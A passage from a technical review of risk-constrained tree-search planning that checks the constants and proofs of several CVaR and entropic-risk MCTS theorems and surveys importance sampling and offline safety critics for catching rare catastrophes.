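The missing constant can be large even in a simple problem. Suppose each of five steps has a 0.1 probability of bad luck, and a catastrophe of cost 1 follows only if all five go wrong, which happens in one run in 100,000. At τ = 0.1, nested CVaR averages only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, so its value is 1. It would be 0 without the catastrophe. A planner that runs every rollout from the root has a 37% chance of missing the catastrophe in 100,000 rollouts, and its estimate is then off by 1. A bound of c/√n on the expected error can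 therefore hold here only if c is at least about 116. At n = 1,000 the bound is then at least about 3.7, although the value lies between 0 and 1.

This construction needs about 3/τᴴ rollouts at horizon H. With τ = 0.1, increasing the horizon from five steps to six raises this number from 300,000 to 3 million. The n^(−1/2) rate does not reflect this growth because it is the same at every depth.

The theorem also bounds the error of a value estimate, not the loss from acting on it. Trinh and colleagues define simple regret as the gap between the best achievable value and the planner's estimate of it. In most of the bandit literature, it means the value lost by taking the recommended action. Suppose the risky action gives a reward of 2, minus 1,000 if a catastrophe occurs. Its CVaR at τ = 0.1 is 2 − 10 = −8, and the safe action is worth 1. A planner whose rollouts include no catastrophe estimates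 the root value at 2, an error of only 1, but recommends the risky action, which is worth 9 less than the safe one.

For ERM-MCTS, Santos and colleagues give more detail. At a single state, the expected error is of order

exp(2βR) n^(−1/2)

where all costs lie between −R and R. R has to bound the immediate cost plus everything that follows, so it is not a bound on the cost of one step. With β = 10 and R = 1, the factor is about 5 × 10⁸. If 20 steps can each cost up to 1, R is 20, and even β = 1 gives a factor of 2 × 10¹⁷.

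Adding a fixed amount to every cost adds the same amount to the ERM, so costs between 0 and 1 can be shifted to lie between −½ and ½. This reduces the factor at β = 10 to e¹⁰, about 22,000. Even then, if the unstated constant is 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 50 billion visits.

No analysis can remove the exponential dependence entirely. At β = 10, a catastrophe of cost 1 that happens once in about 3,450 uses raises the ERM from 0 to 0.2. To guarantee an error below 0.1, a planner must distinguish this case from one with no catastrophe, and it needs about 10,300 visits for a 95% chance of seeing the catastrophe. At β = 25, a catastrophe with the same effect on the ERM has probability 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the planner needs about 1.5 billion visits. ERM-MCTS matched the optimal policy at β = 25 with 5,000 rollouts because the hazards in those tests were common, but the theorem does not assume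 this. Santos and colleagues point out that Mortensen and Talebi found a similar exponential dependence for a method that first estimates a full model.

The theorem for the whole tree guarantees convergence and bounds large errors, again with unstated constants, and the exploration bonus it requires depends on those constants. The proof sets the exponents ξ level by level, and each has to be more than four times the one above it. For the bin-packing problem, with a horizon of 5, the exponent at the lowest level has to exceed 2,388. If costs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the bonus coefficient just above the leaves would then have to be about 15 by the standard tail bound for averages, even when β is close to zero. For the four-state problem, with a horizon of 20, the coefficient would be almost half a million.

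Santos and colleagues set the bonus coefficient to 0.3 in their main experiments. Tuning it was sensible because a search with the prescribed bonus would spread its visits almost evenly at these budgets, but the theorem does not cover the planner they tested.

### A bound with all its constants

CVaR-MCTS is the exception, because Zhang and colleagues state a number of visits. If the estimated CVaR at a node is within Δ, the true CVaR is at most Δ + ε with probability 1 − δ once the node has had

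N ≥ 4 ln(2K/δ) / (τ²ε²)

visits. With one constraint, τ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 147,556 visits.

The requirement applies to every node. Suppose a tree has four actions per state, each with one outcome, and the planner makes three decisions. Even if it divides its rollouts equally, it needs about 2.4 million to give each of the 16 states at the third decision enough visits. In the grid experiment, both planners brought the CVaR below the limit within 2,000 episodes, which Zhang and colleagues present as a demonstration of the theorem's finite-sample robustness. The result shows that the planners worked on this grid, but they had far less data than the theorem requires.

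If the only cost is a catastrophe of cost 1, a much simpler calculation gives the same assurance. In that case, a CVaR of at most 0.1 at τ = 0.1 means a failure probability of at most 0.01. If a fixed policy runs 299 times without a failure, the failure probability is at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The table compares this binomial bound with three others for τ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, when the planner has seen no cost. The margin is the highest CVaR consistent with the data.

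| Bound | Margin after 1,000 visits | Visits for a margin of 0.1 | Visits for a margin of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR-MCTS theorem | 1.21 | 147,556 | 59 million |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 0.43 | 18,445 | 7.4 million |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.09 | 862 | 17,200 |
| Binomial, costs of 0 or 1 only | 0.03 | 299 | 5,990 |

In the running example, a margin of 0.005 corresponds to the threshold of 0.0005 on the failure probability. At 1,000 visits, the theorem's margin exceeds the largest possible cost, so it does not rule out any possible cost.

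The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest gap between the observed distribution and the true one. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the observed variance, which is zero here. The bounds in the first two rows don't use the variance, so the number of visits grows as 1/(τε)², compared with 1/(τε) in the last two. The binomial bound loses its advantage if costs can take many values, but the Bernstein bound still applies.

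The theorem's requirement is closer to the number of visits actually needed once failures appear. Suppose the failure probability p is 0.05 and the planner wants to estimate the CVaR at τ = 0.1, which is 0.5, to within 0.1. It has to estimate p to within 0.01, which takes about 1,825 visits. At τ = 0.01, with p = 0.005, the same precision in the CVaR takes about 19,100. The number of visits needed in this problem grows like 1/τ, while the theorem's requirement grows like 1/τ², from 147,556 visits to almost 15 million.

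### Where the CVaR-MCTS proofs fall short

A loose bound would still be a valid one, but several steps in the proofs of Zhang and colleagues do not hold as written.

The proof of the safety bound uses N for the number of rollouts averaged in one formula and for the number of steps in a rollout in the next. It then sets N equal to the horizon H and ends with a lower bound on H. Taken literally, the result requires rollouts of 147,556 steps, while those in the driving tests had 20. Longer rollouts cannot replace additional ones. If the risky action is taken only once, at the start of the run, extra steps give no more information about it.

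In the main text, Zhang and colleagues describe N as the number of visits to each node, and the bound makes sense if N means that. But the proof also divides the total cost by the number of steps, so that it lies between 0 and 1. An error of 0.1 on that scale is an error of 2 in the total cost of a 20-step run. To reduce the error in the total to 0.1, the planner would need 400 times as many visits, about 59 million.

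The proof has another gap. The formula for CVaR minimises over a level v, but the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, to a single fixed v and then uses the result for the worst v. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality closes this gap because it covers all levels at once. For a cost between 0 and 1, the average excess over v is the area under the curve of the probability that the cost exceeds z, from z = v to z = 1. If the estimated probability is off by at most some amount at every z, so is the area. The repaired bound needs 18,445 visits, an eighth of the number the theorem requires, because the theorem's constant is larger than necessary.

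The repair still assumes independent samples, and tree search violates that assumption because each rollout's actions depend on what earlier rollouts found. The stored costs therefore come from a policy that changes during the search. Suppose the search spends its first 900 visits to an action on a continuation without hazards, then switches to one that has a slightly higher reward and fails with probability 0.01. After 1,000 visits, the expected share of failures in the stored costs is 0.001, but the policy that the agent is about to follow fails ten times as often. A bound for independent samples would hold with at least 95% probability for the failure rate of a fixed mixture of the two policies, but the agent will follow only the second.

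The failure probability δ is also divided among the constraints but not among the nodes. If a tree has 1,000 nodes and each may fail with probability 0.05, about 50 can be wrong at the same time. For the guarantee to hold at every node at once, the logarithm has to include the number of nodes, which raises the requirement from 147,556 visits per node to about 424,000.

According to another theorem for CVaR-MCTS, its Lagrange multiplier λ approaches the optimum with an error of order 1/√t after t updates. The proof bounds the squared error after each update by the previous squared error plus a positive term, so the bound can only grow. With steps of size 1/t, the added terms have a finite total, so the recursion shows that the error stays bounded but not that it shrinks.

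The proof also assumes that each update uses an unbiased estimate of the CVaR, and Zhang and colleagues write that this estimate comes from a single trajectory. The CVaR of one trajectory is its cost. For the risky action, that cost averages 0.001, a tenth of the true CVaR at τ = 0.1.

The theorem on regret has a different gap, because its description of the constant c omits a sum used in the proof. The theorem bounds regret, the reward lost during the search compared with the best feasible policy, by c√(T ln T) after T rollouts. It describes c as depending on the exploration constants, the number of constraints and the horizon. The proof also uses κ, the sum of 1/g² over every inferior action at every state, where g is the amount by which the action falls short of the best one, and treats κ as a constant.

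The tree with four actions and three levels of decisions has 63 inferior actions. If each falls short by 0.1, κ's sum is 6,300, and the proof's upper bound on inferior choices is 113,400 × ln T even when λ is zero. At T = 1,000 the bound is about 783,000, but the search makes only 3,000 choices in total. The bound becomes informative only at about 500,000 rollouts, where it falls below the number of choices made. The tree grows exponentially with depth, and κ grows with it.

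A positive λ makes the bound worse. The proof assumes λ is at most K, which is 1 with a single constraint, but the planner's update rule has no such cap. In the running example, the risky action earns 1 more than the safe one and has a CVaR of 0.01 at τ = 0.1, so the two tie only at λ = 100.

Low regret doesn't show that a search is safe either. Regret measures how far each rollout's reward falls below the best reward available under the constraint, so a search can lower its regret by breaking the constraint. In the running example, the best feasible policy earns 1.5. A search that always takes the risky action earns 2, so its regret is −0.5 per rollout, well within the bound.

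### W-MCTS and the size of its margin

W-MCTS adds a margin for estimation error, and its safety theorem gives a probability of at least

1 − 2/T² − 2 exp(−2ε₀²)

that the true CVaR is within the limit whenever the estimate plus the margin is. The last term does not depend on the number of rollouts. If ε₀ is below about 0.59, the last term exceeds 1 and the guaranteed probability is negative, whatever the budget. At ε₀ = 0.1, where the margin looked small enough to be useful, the formula gives −0.96.

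For 95% confidence, ε₀ has to be about 1.36. At τ = 0.1, the margin is then 13.6/√N, which is 0.43 after 1,000 visits and falls to 0.1 after 18,445. The standard Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives the same margins, so W-MCTS's guarantee is exactly as strong if the user chooses ε₀ correctly.

One step in the proof of this theorem fails as written. The proof derives that the observed distribution is further than ε from the true one with probability at most

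(8/ε) exp(−Tε²/2)

and then replaces this with 2 exp(−2Tε²), which is much smaller. At T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the first expression is 0.54 and the second is 4 × 10⁻⁹. The justification relies on 8/ε being at most 16, which is false for any ε below one half. The smaller bound is nevertheless correct for independent samples, because the distance in question is never larger than the gap that the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality controls.

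The margin is also too small for rarely tried actions, because it depends on the number of visits to the state, not the action. In the scaled example, the worse action gets 36 of 1,000 visits, and its margin is about five times too small. With ε₀ = 1.36, the bound on its failure probability rises from 0.05 to 1.75. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this bound guarantees nothing for the actions that the planner has tried least.

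### The price of never exceeding the limit

In sample-complexity theory, the number of simulator calls any algorithm needs depends on whether the planner may slightly exceed the limit. Of the two rates quoted earlier, SAH³/ε² applies if it may and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it may not, where ζ is the margin by which the safest policy stays under the limit. The second rate is larger by a factor of H²/ζ². For 1,000 states, four actions, a horizon of 20 and a reward error of ε = 1, the first rate gives 32 million samples, while the second gives 12.8 billion with ζ = 1 and 1.28 trillion with ζ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. A tree search that plans from one state can need fewer samples, but ζ still matters because it can't exceed Δ, which is tiny when there is a strict limit on a rare catastrophe.

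The running example shows where the cost comes from. A planner that plugs in its estimate of p exceeds the limit on average, as T-UCT's coin-toss rule did. To stay within the limit with 95% confidence, the planner can use the binomial upper bound on p in place of the estimate, and play the risky action with probability Δ divided by that bound. After 1,000 clean visits, the bound is 0.003 and the probability is one sixth. After one catastrophe in 1,000 visits, the bound is about 0.0047 and the probability falls to about 0.11. The averages over all possible search results are:

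| Rule and visits to the risky action | Share of risky choices | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate, 1,000 | 0.61 | 1.61 | 0.00061 |
| Upper bound, 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 0.00012 |
| Upper bound, 10,000 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.00031 |
| Upper bound, 100,000 | 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.00043 |
| Exact p | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.00050 |

At 1,000 visits, the cautious rule loses about three quarters of the half unit of reward available under the constraint and uses only a quarter of its cost allowance. It needs about 100,000 visits to recover most of the loss. A different search algorithm would not change this tradeoff much, because the rule already uses every visit and the lower bounds apply to any planner that learns p only by sampling.

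## Can a planner be made to see rare catastrophes sooner?

The lower bounds on sightings apply to a planner that sees every outcome at its natural frequency. Some simulators let the planner change those frequencies, so it can draw a catastrophe far more often than one really happens and then correct its estimates. This technique, importance sampling, replaces the true distribution of outcomes with another one, the proposal. Each sampled outcome then counts with a weight equal to

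true probability / proposal probability

In the running example, suppose the proposal raises the probability of the catastrophe from 0.001 to 0.1. A catastrophe then has a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and a clean outcome has a weight of 0.999/0.9 = 1.11. The weighted cost still has the correct mean, 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but its variance falls from 0.000999 to 0.000009 per rollout, a factor of 111. The chance that 100 rollouts contain no catastrophe drops from 90% to less than 1 in 30,000. Estimating p within 50% takes about 139 visits, down from 15,350. Under the coin-toss rule, a planner with 100 visits plays the risky action 55% of the time, compared with 91% under plain sampling and 50% with the exact p.

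The gain is largest for actions that the search rarely tries. UCT gives the worse-looking action 36 of 1,000 rollouts, and over those 36 the proposal raises the chance of seeing the hazard at least once from 3.5% to 98%.

Computing the weight in the one-step example requires knowing p, which makes sampling unnecessary. Importance sampling becomes useful when the probability of each random input is known but the combinations that end in catastrophe are not. In the earlier problem, five unlucky steps in a row, each with probability 0.1, cause a catastrophe. Plain sampling needs about 300,000 rollouts to include at least one catastrophe with 95% confidence. If the proposal raises the probability of bad luck to 0.5 at every step, one rollout in 32 ends in catastrophe on average, and 95 rollouts are enough. Each catastrophe then has a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁵ = 0.00032, and 0.00032/32 gives the true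 probability of 1 in 100,000.

### Where the weights go in the tree

A cost depends only on the random draws made before it. When the planner backs up a cost to a node, it should therefore multiply the cost by the weights of the draws between the node and the cost, and leave out the weights of later draws, which would only add noise.

The planner can then divide the weighted total by the number of visits or by the sum of the weights. Suppose 100 visits to the risky action include 15 catastrophes, when 10 are expected under the proposal. Dividing by visits gives an estimated cost of 0.0015 and an estimated reward of 1.89, although the true reward is always 2. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the correct reward but a slightly higher cost of 0.00159. Unlike dividing by visits, this method is biased, but the bias is small and vanishes as the number of visits grows, and the overall error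 is often smaller.

Visit counts need the same correction wherever the planner uses them as probabilities. Sampling from the proposal, Threshold UCT would count about 10 catastrophes in 100 visits and put the cost at 0.1, 200 times the limit Δ = 0.0005, unless it first multiplied each next state's count by its weight. POMCP reuses simulated states as the next belief, so these states need weights too. Without them, the agent would greatly overestimate the probability of the hazardous state at its next decision.

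The exploration bonus is harder to fix because it uses N(s,a) to measure how much the planner has learned, and no single count is right for both the cost and reward estimates. After 100 visits under the proposal, the cost estimate is about as accurate as it would be after 11,100 visits without it. The reward estimate is only about as accurate as it would be after 90, if the planner divides by the sum of the weights.

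Weights also multiply along a path. If the proposal raises the hazard to 0.1 at each of 100 steps, a run without a catastrophe has a weight of about 34,000 and almost never occurs in simulation, although 90% of real runs are of this kind. The planner would therefore learn almost nothing about ordinary reward. Raising the hazard to only 0.01 per step works much better, because about 63% of rollouts then include a catastrophe and a run without one has a weight of 2.5.

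### When the proposal misses a hazard

If the proposal gives a hazard zero probability, the planner never samples it, and weighting cannot correct the estimate. A less obvious failure occurs when an action has several hazards and the proposal raises the probability of only some of them. Suppose the risky action has two kinds of catastrophe, each with probability 0.0005, and the proposal raises the first to 0.1 and keeps the other outcomes in their original proportions. After 1,000 visits, the planner's estimate for the first kind is accurate to within about 10%. There is a 64% chance that it has not sampled the second kind at all, in which case its estimate of the total probability of catastrophe is about 0.0005, half the true value and right at the limit.

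The samples don't reveal this error. The estimate is stable and the weights look well behaved because the samples that would disturb them are missing. A common safeguard is to draw some of the rollouts from the true distribution. If half come from it, no weight can exceed 2, so sampling the neglected hazard late in the search cannot change the estimate much. The planner still finds that hazard only at about its natural rate.

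### Importance sampling in an online planner

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2019) added importance sampling to the POMDP planner DESPOT in *Importance sampling for online planning under uncertainty*. IS-DESPOT draws the planner's fixed set of random scenarios from a proposal distribution and weights the reward at each step by the importance weights of the draws up to that step. DESPOT guides its search with upper and lower bounds on value instead of an exploration bonus, so it avoids the problem with N(s,a).

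To choose the proposal, Luo and colleagues prove that the best way to estimate the value of a fixed policy is to sample each state in proportion to

true probability × √(m² + v)

where m is the mean and v the variance of the total reward that follows from that state. Since m and v are unknown, they run ordinary DESPOT in 50,000 simulations beforehand. They describe each state by a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest mine, sort the simulated states into bins by these features, and compute m and v for each bin.

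In AsymmetricTiger, one of the test problems for IS-DESPOT, a tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.99 and behind the right door with probability 0.01. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10. The penalty for meeting the tiger is 100 on the left and 10,000 on the right. Listening has a penalty of 1 and gives the correct side 85% of the time. The square root is about 5 when the tiger is on the left and 756 when it is on the right, so the proposal puts the tiger on the right in 60% of scenarios. IS-DESPOT performed close to the optimal policy with 32 scenarios, while DESPOT did not reach that level with 500.

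Listening makes the hazard rarer, which is one likely reason that 500 scenarios are not enough even though the hazard starts with probability 0.01. After one sound from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the right falls to 0.0018. Opening the right door is still a bad choice, worth about −7.8 on average, but 41% of the time none of the 500 plain scenarios has the tiger on the right, so opening that door looks like a certain gain of 10.

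The table gives the average total reward on five problems, with one second of planning per step. "By visits" and "by weights" refer to the two ways of averaging described above.

| Problem | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, by visits | IS-DESPOT, by weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsymmetricTiger | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Demining | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
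| Rocksample, 15 × 15 | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Partially observable Pac-Man | 294.16 | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

Importance sampling helped most on AsymmetricTiger and on Demining, where a robot searches a field of 100 squares, each with a 5% chance of containing a mine, and receives a penalty of 1,000 for stepping on one. The improvement on Demining came from fewer explosions. On Rocksample, which has no rare states with large penalties, importance sampling made no real difference. On collision avoidance, the version that divides by visits had a small lead, but it is within the noise.

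Luo and colleagues also prove that IS-DESPOT keeps DESPOT's performance guarantee, but with the error term multiplied by the largest single-step weight raised to the power of the search depth. If a catastrophe with probability 0.001 is sampled with probability 0.1 and the search depth is 20, that factor is about 8. Any proposal that differs from the true distribution gives some outcome a weight above 1, because both distributions sum to one. The theorem therefore can't show that importance sampling helps, and the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

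A planner has to compare many policies, but the best proposal is specific to one policy. They also prove that a proposal built for one policy works for similar ones, provided that the mean and variance of the reward from each state are not much larger under the new policy. The two actions of the running example fail this condition. The safe action's return has no variance, so a proposal built for it would not draw the catastrophe more often. A planner would have this proposal if its simulations came from a cautious policy.

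### Learning where the failures are

If nobody knows which inputs lead to a catastrophe, a program can search for them. Corso and colleagues train a proposal distribution to choose the disturbances acting on a system, such as random pushes on a pendulum that a controller tries to balance. The rest of the simulator can stay a black box because its unknown probabilities cancel out of the importance weight. At first almost no run fails, so the method counts the worst few runs of each batch as failures and tightens the threshold until only true failures count. This requires a score for how close each run came to failing.

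The pendulum fell in about 2 runs out of 100,000. With 50,000 simulated runs, plain sampling's estimate of that probability was off by about 100% on average, while estimates from the best learned proposals were off by 10% to 11%.

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, which makes it a good test of whether a method misses hazards. With continuous disturbances, a single proposal usually found only one side, and the resulting estimate was about half the true probability. The spread over ten repetitions was only 2%, so agreement between repeated runs does not show that an estimate is right. When two proposals were trained together, each covered one side, and most of the error disappeared. Drawing some runs from the true distribution did not help here, and initial experiments failed when many disturbances acted at once.

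Xu and colleagues, whose method needed 552 episodes on the lava grid, treat the environment as an opponent that adjusts its behaviour after every step. Their hardest test was a left turn at an intersection, where another car causes a crash with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Plain simulation would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of at least one crash. Their method settled after about 1,000 episodes, and 75% of its simulated episodes ended in a crash by then. Over five repetitions, however, the average estimate was about 60% too high, and the standard deviation was 1.7 times the true probability.

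In the same test, a rival method produced crashes more often than Xu and colleagues' method but estimated the crash probability at almost zero. They suspect that the rival method concentrated on only some of the ways to crash. A high rate of simulated failures is therefore an unreliable sign of a good proposal distribution.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models, with the stated aim of measuring rare and harmful actions by autonomous agents. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare output often, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original, and then weights each output by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. Yang and colleagues tested 319 events with probabilities down to about 10⁻⁹ on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. When they estimated how often a given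 word fragment appears on GPT-2 Small, for a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method used less than 1/800 of the computing time of plain sampling, including training. After training on 38,400 outputs per event, 95% of estimates made from 128 further outputs fell within a factor of about 15 of the true probability for a typical event rarer than 10⁻⁷. For a three-word sequence that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, training took more computing time than it saved. The events were words, word combinations and profanity scores, so the method has not yet been tested on an agent's actions. Yang and colleagues also warn that the observed weights cannot be used to prove that the copy covers every path to the event.

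These learned proposals are all used to estimate the failure probability of a fixed policy or model, and they take at least hundreds of runs to train. A planner with 1,000 rollouts per decision has too few to train one for every action it considers, so the training has to happen before the agent starts to act.

### Training a safety critic beforehand

*C-MCTS* also moves work offline, but it stores the result as a cost prediction instead of a proposal. It assumes two simulators. A fast and rough one runs during planning, and an accurate one, too slow for that, runs only in training. The cost predictor, called a safety critic, is an ensemble of neural networks, each of which estimates the expected future cost of an action in a state. Training repeats this loop:

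1. Gather data. Tree search maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the agent acts in the accurate simulator. After round k, the price changes by (α₀/k) × (average cost − Δ), where α₀ is a step size. The rounds stop when the average cost is at most Δ and no more than a small tolerance below it.
2. Train the networks on the data from all rounds. Each network learns to predict the immediate cost plus its own prediction for the next state and action.
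3. Test the planner with the new critic. If its cost exceeds the limit, return to step 1 and use this critic to prune the search there.

The data from every λ is deliberately kept because low values produce runs that break the limit and high values produce overly cautious ones. Together, these runs cover the states where the choice of action decides whether a run stays within the limit.

After training, the planner needs no λ. When the search expands a node, the critic predicts the cost of every action as a mean and a standard deviation across the networks. If the standard deviation is above a cut-off, the planner ignores the prediction and keeps the action in the tree, even if the predicted cost is high. Otherwise it adds the predicted cost to the cost already incurred on the path and deletes the action if the total exceeds Δ.

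The main tests used Rocksample, with a cost of 1 for each sensor measurement and a limit of 1 on the total discounted cost. Over 100 episodes per setting, the planner stayed close to the limit and below it on average, and exceeded it in fewer episodes than a version of CC-POMCP did. The table compares the search effort and the rewards:

| Rocksample problem | CC-POMCP: rollouts, reward | C-MCTS: rollouts, reward |
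|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, 7 rocks | 1,048,576, 13.72 | 1,024, 13.93 |
| 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 1,048,576, 9.83 | 1,024, 11.0 |
| 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 1,048,576, 5.26 | 1,024, 7.14 |
| 15 × 15 grid, 15 rocks | not achieved | 256, 14.29 |

The thousandfold saving does not count training or the time the critic takes at each expansion. The researchers did not compare running times because their code was in Python and the competing method's was in C++. The costs in these tests were also easy to learn, since a measurement always costs 1.

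In the second problem, Safe Gridworld, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid to the top right corner and is not allowed to enter unsafe squares. In eight squares along the top, wind pushes the agent down with probability 0.3. The fast simulator used for planning had no wind, and the one used for training had it with probability 0.25. CC-POMCP, with about a million rollouts per decision, used both the route along the top and the one on the right, and it entered unsafe squares. C-MCTS, with 512 rollouts, used only the route on the right and had no violations in 100 episodes.

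After a hundred episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. The error in the training wind also mattered little, because with a limit of zero the critic only has to learn that the risk exists. With a positive limit, a critic trained with a wind of 0.25 would underestimate the cost of each windy square by a sixth.

### What the ablations found

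The researchers varied three parts of the method on the 7 × 7 Rocksample problem, again with 100 runs per setting. Most surprisingly, the agent stayed within the cost limit with an uncertainty cut-off of 0.5, but with a stricter cut-off of 0.1 its average cost exceeded the limit and it had many more violations. The stricter cut-off discarded most of the critic's predictions, so the planner could not use them to delete actions. A planner that deleted actions with uncertain predictions would make the opposite error and rule out anything unfamiliar.

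Neither cut-off would be very useful in the running example. The critic would have to distinguish a cost of 0.001 from a limit of 0.0005, but even the strict test would accept networks that disagree by 0.05.

They also trained the critic in a simulator that overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor. With a maximum error of 32.5%, the agent violated the limit after deployment, because the critic had learned to give the measurements too much weight. With a maximum error of 11.7%, the agent behaved more safely. Shortening the planning horizon during training also caused violations, because the critic learned the costs of a worse policy than the one the agent later used.

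*C-MCTS* includes a proof sketch that training ends with a planner that meets the limit. In the sketch, if the critic underestimates the cost of an action, the agent takes that action in the accurate simulator, the run turns out unsafe, and the next critic corrects the error. For a hazard with p = 0.001, however, about 999 of every 1,000 such runs turn out safe, and training on them lowers the estimate further. The correction works only if the training contains thousands of visits to the hazard. That is feasible offline, and making the hazard more frequent in the accurate simulator would require less computation, provided that the training weights the samples to account for the change. Xu and colleagues suggest a related step, training agents against their learned opponent.

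### Hazards that the simulator does not contain

All these methods depend on someone putting the hazard into a simulator. Luo and colleagues chose features that already indicated the danger, such as the distance to a mine. Corso and colleagues need a model of the disturbances and a score for near failures. For the rarest crash, Xu and colleagues started from a proposal distribution that was already skewed and more spread out than the true behaviour, so that some crashes would occur early.

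Learning a proposal from ordinary simulations has the same problem, because the simulations may contain no failures. If a failure occurs in one run in 100,000, then 50,000 simulations contain no example of it 61% of the time. The data then gives no basis for raising the failure's probability, and the learned proposal may lower it. In the aircraft problem, the learned importance was exactly zero for states where a collision was impossible, which was correct, but the same rule would give zero to any state whose simulated returns all happened to be zero.

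In Safe Gridworld, CC-POMCP's simulator had no gusts of wind, so none appeared in its million rollouts, and more rollouts would not have produced one. Importance sampling would not have helped either, because a proposal distribution can only raise the frequency of events that the simulator can produce.

A hazard that is in the simulator with the wrong probability causes an error that is harder to notice. Suppose the true p is 0.001 but the simulator uses 0.0001. If the proposal samples the hazard with probability 0.1, 1,000 visits give an estimate of 0.0001, accurate to about 10% of the simulator's value. The risky action then appears, with good statistical confidence, to use a fifth of its allowance, when it really uses twice the allowance. More rollouts only make the wrong estimate more precise. Records of real use could correct it, but only after thousands of uses of the risky action.
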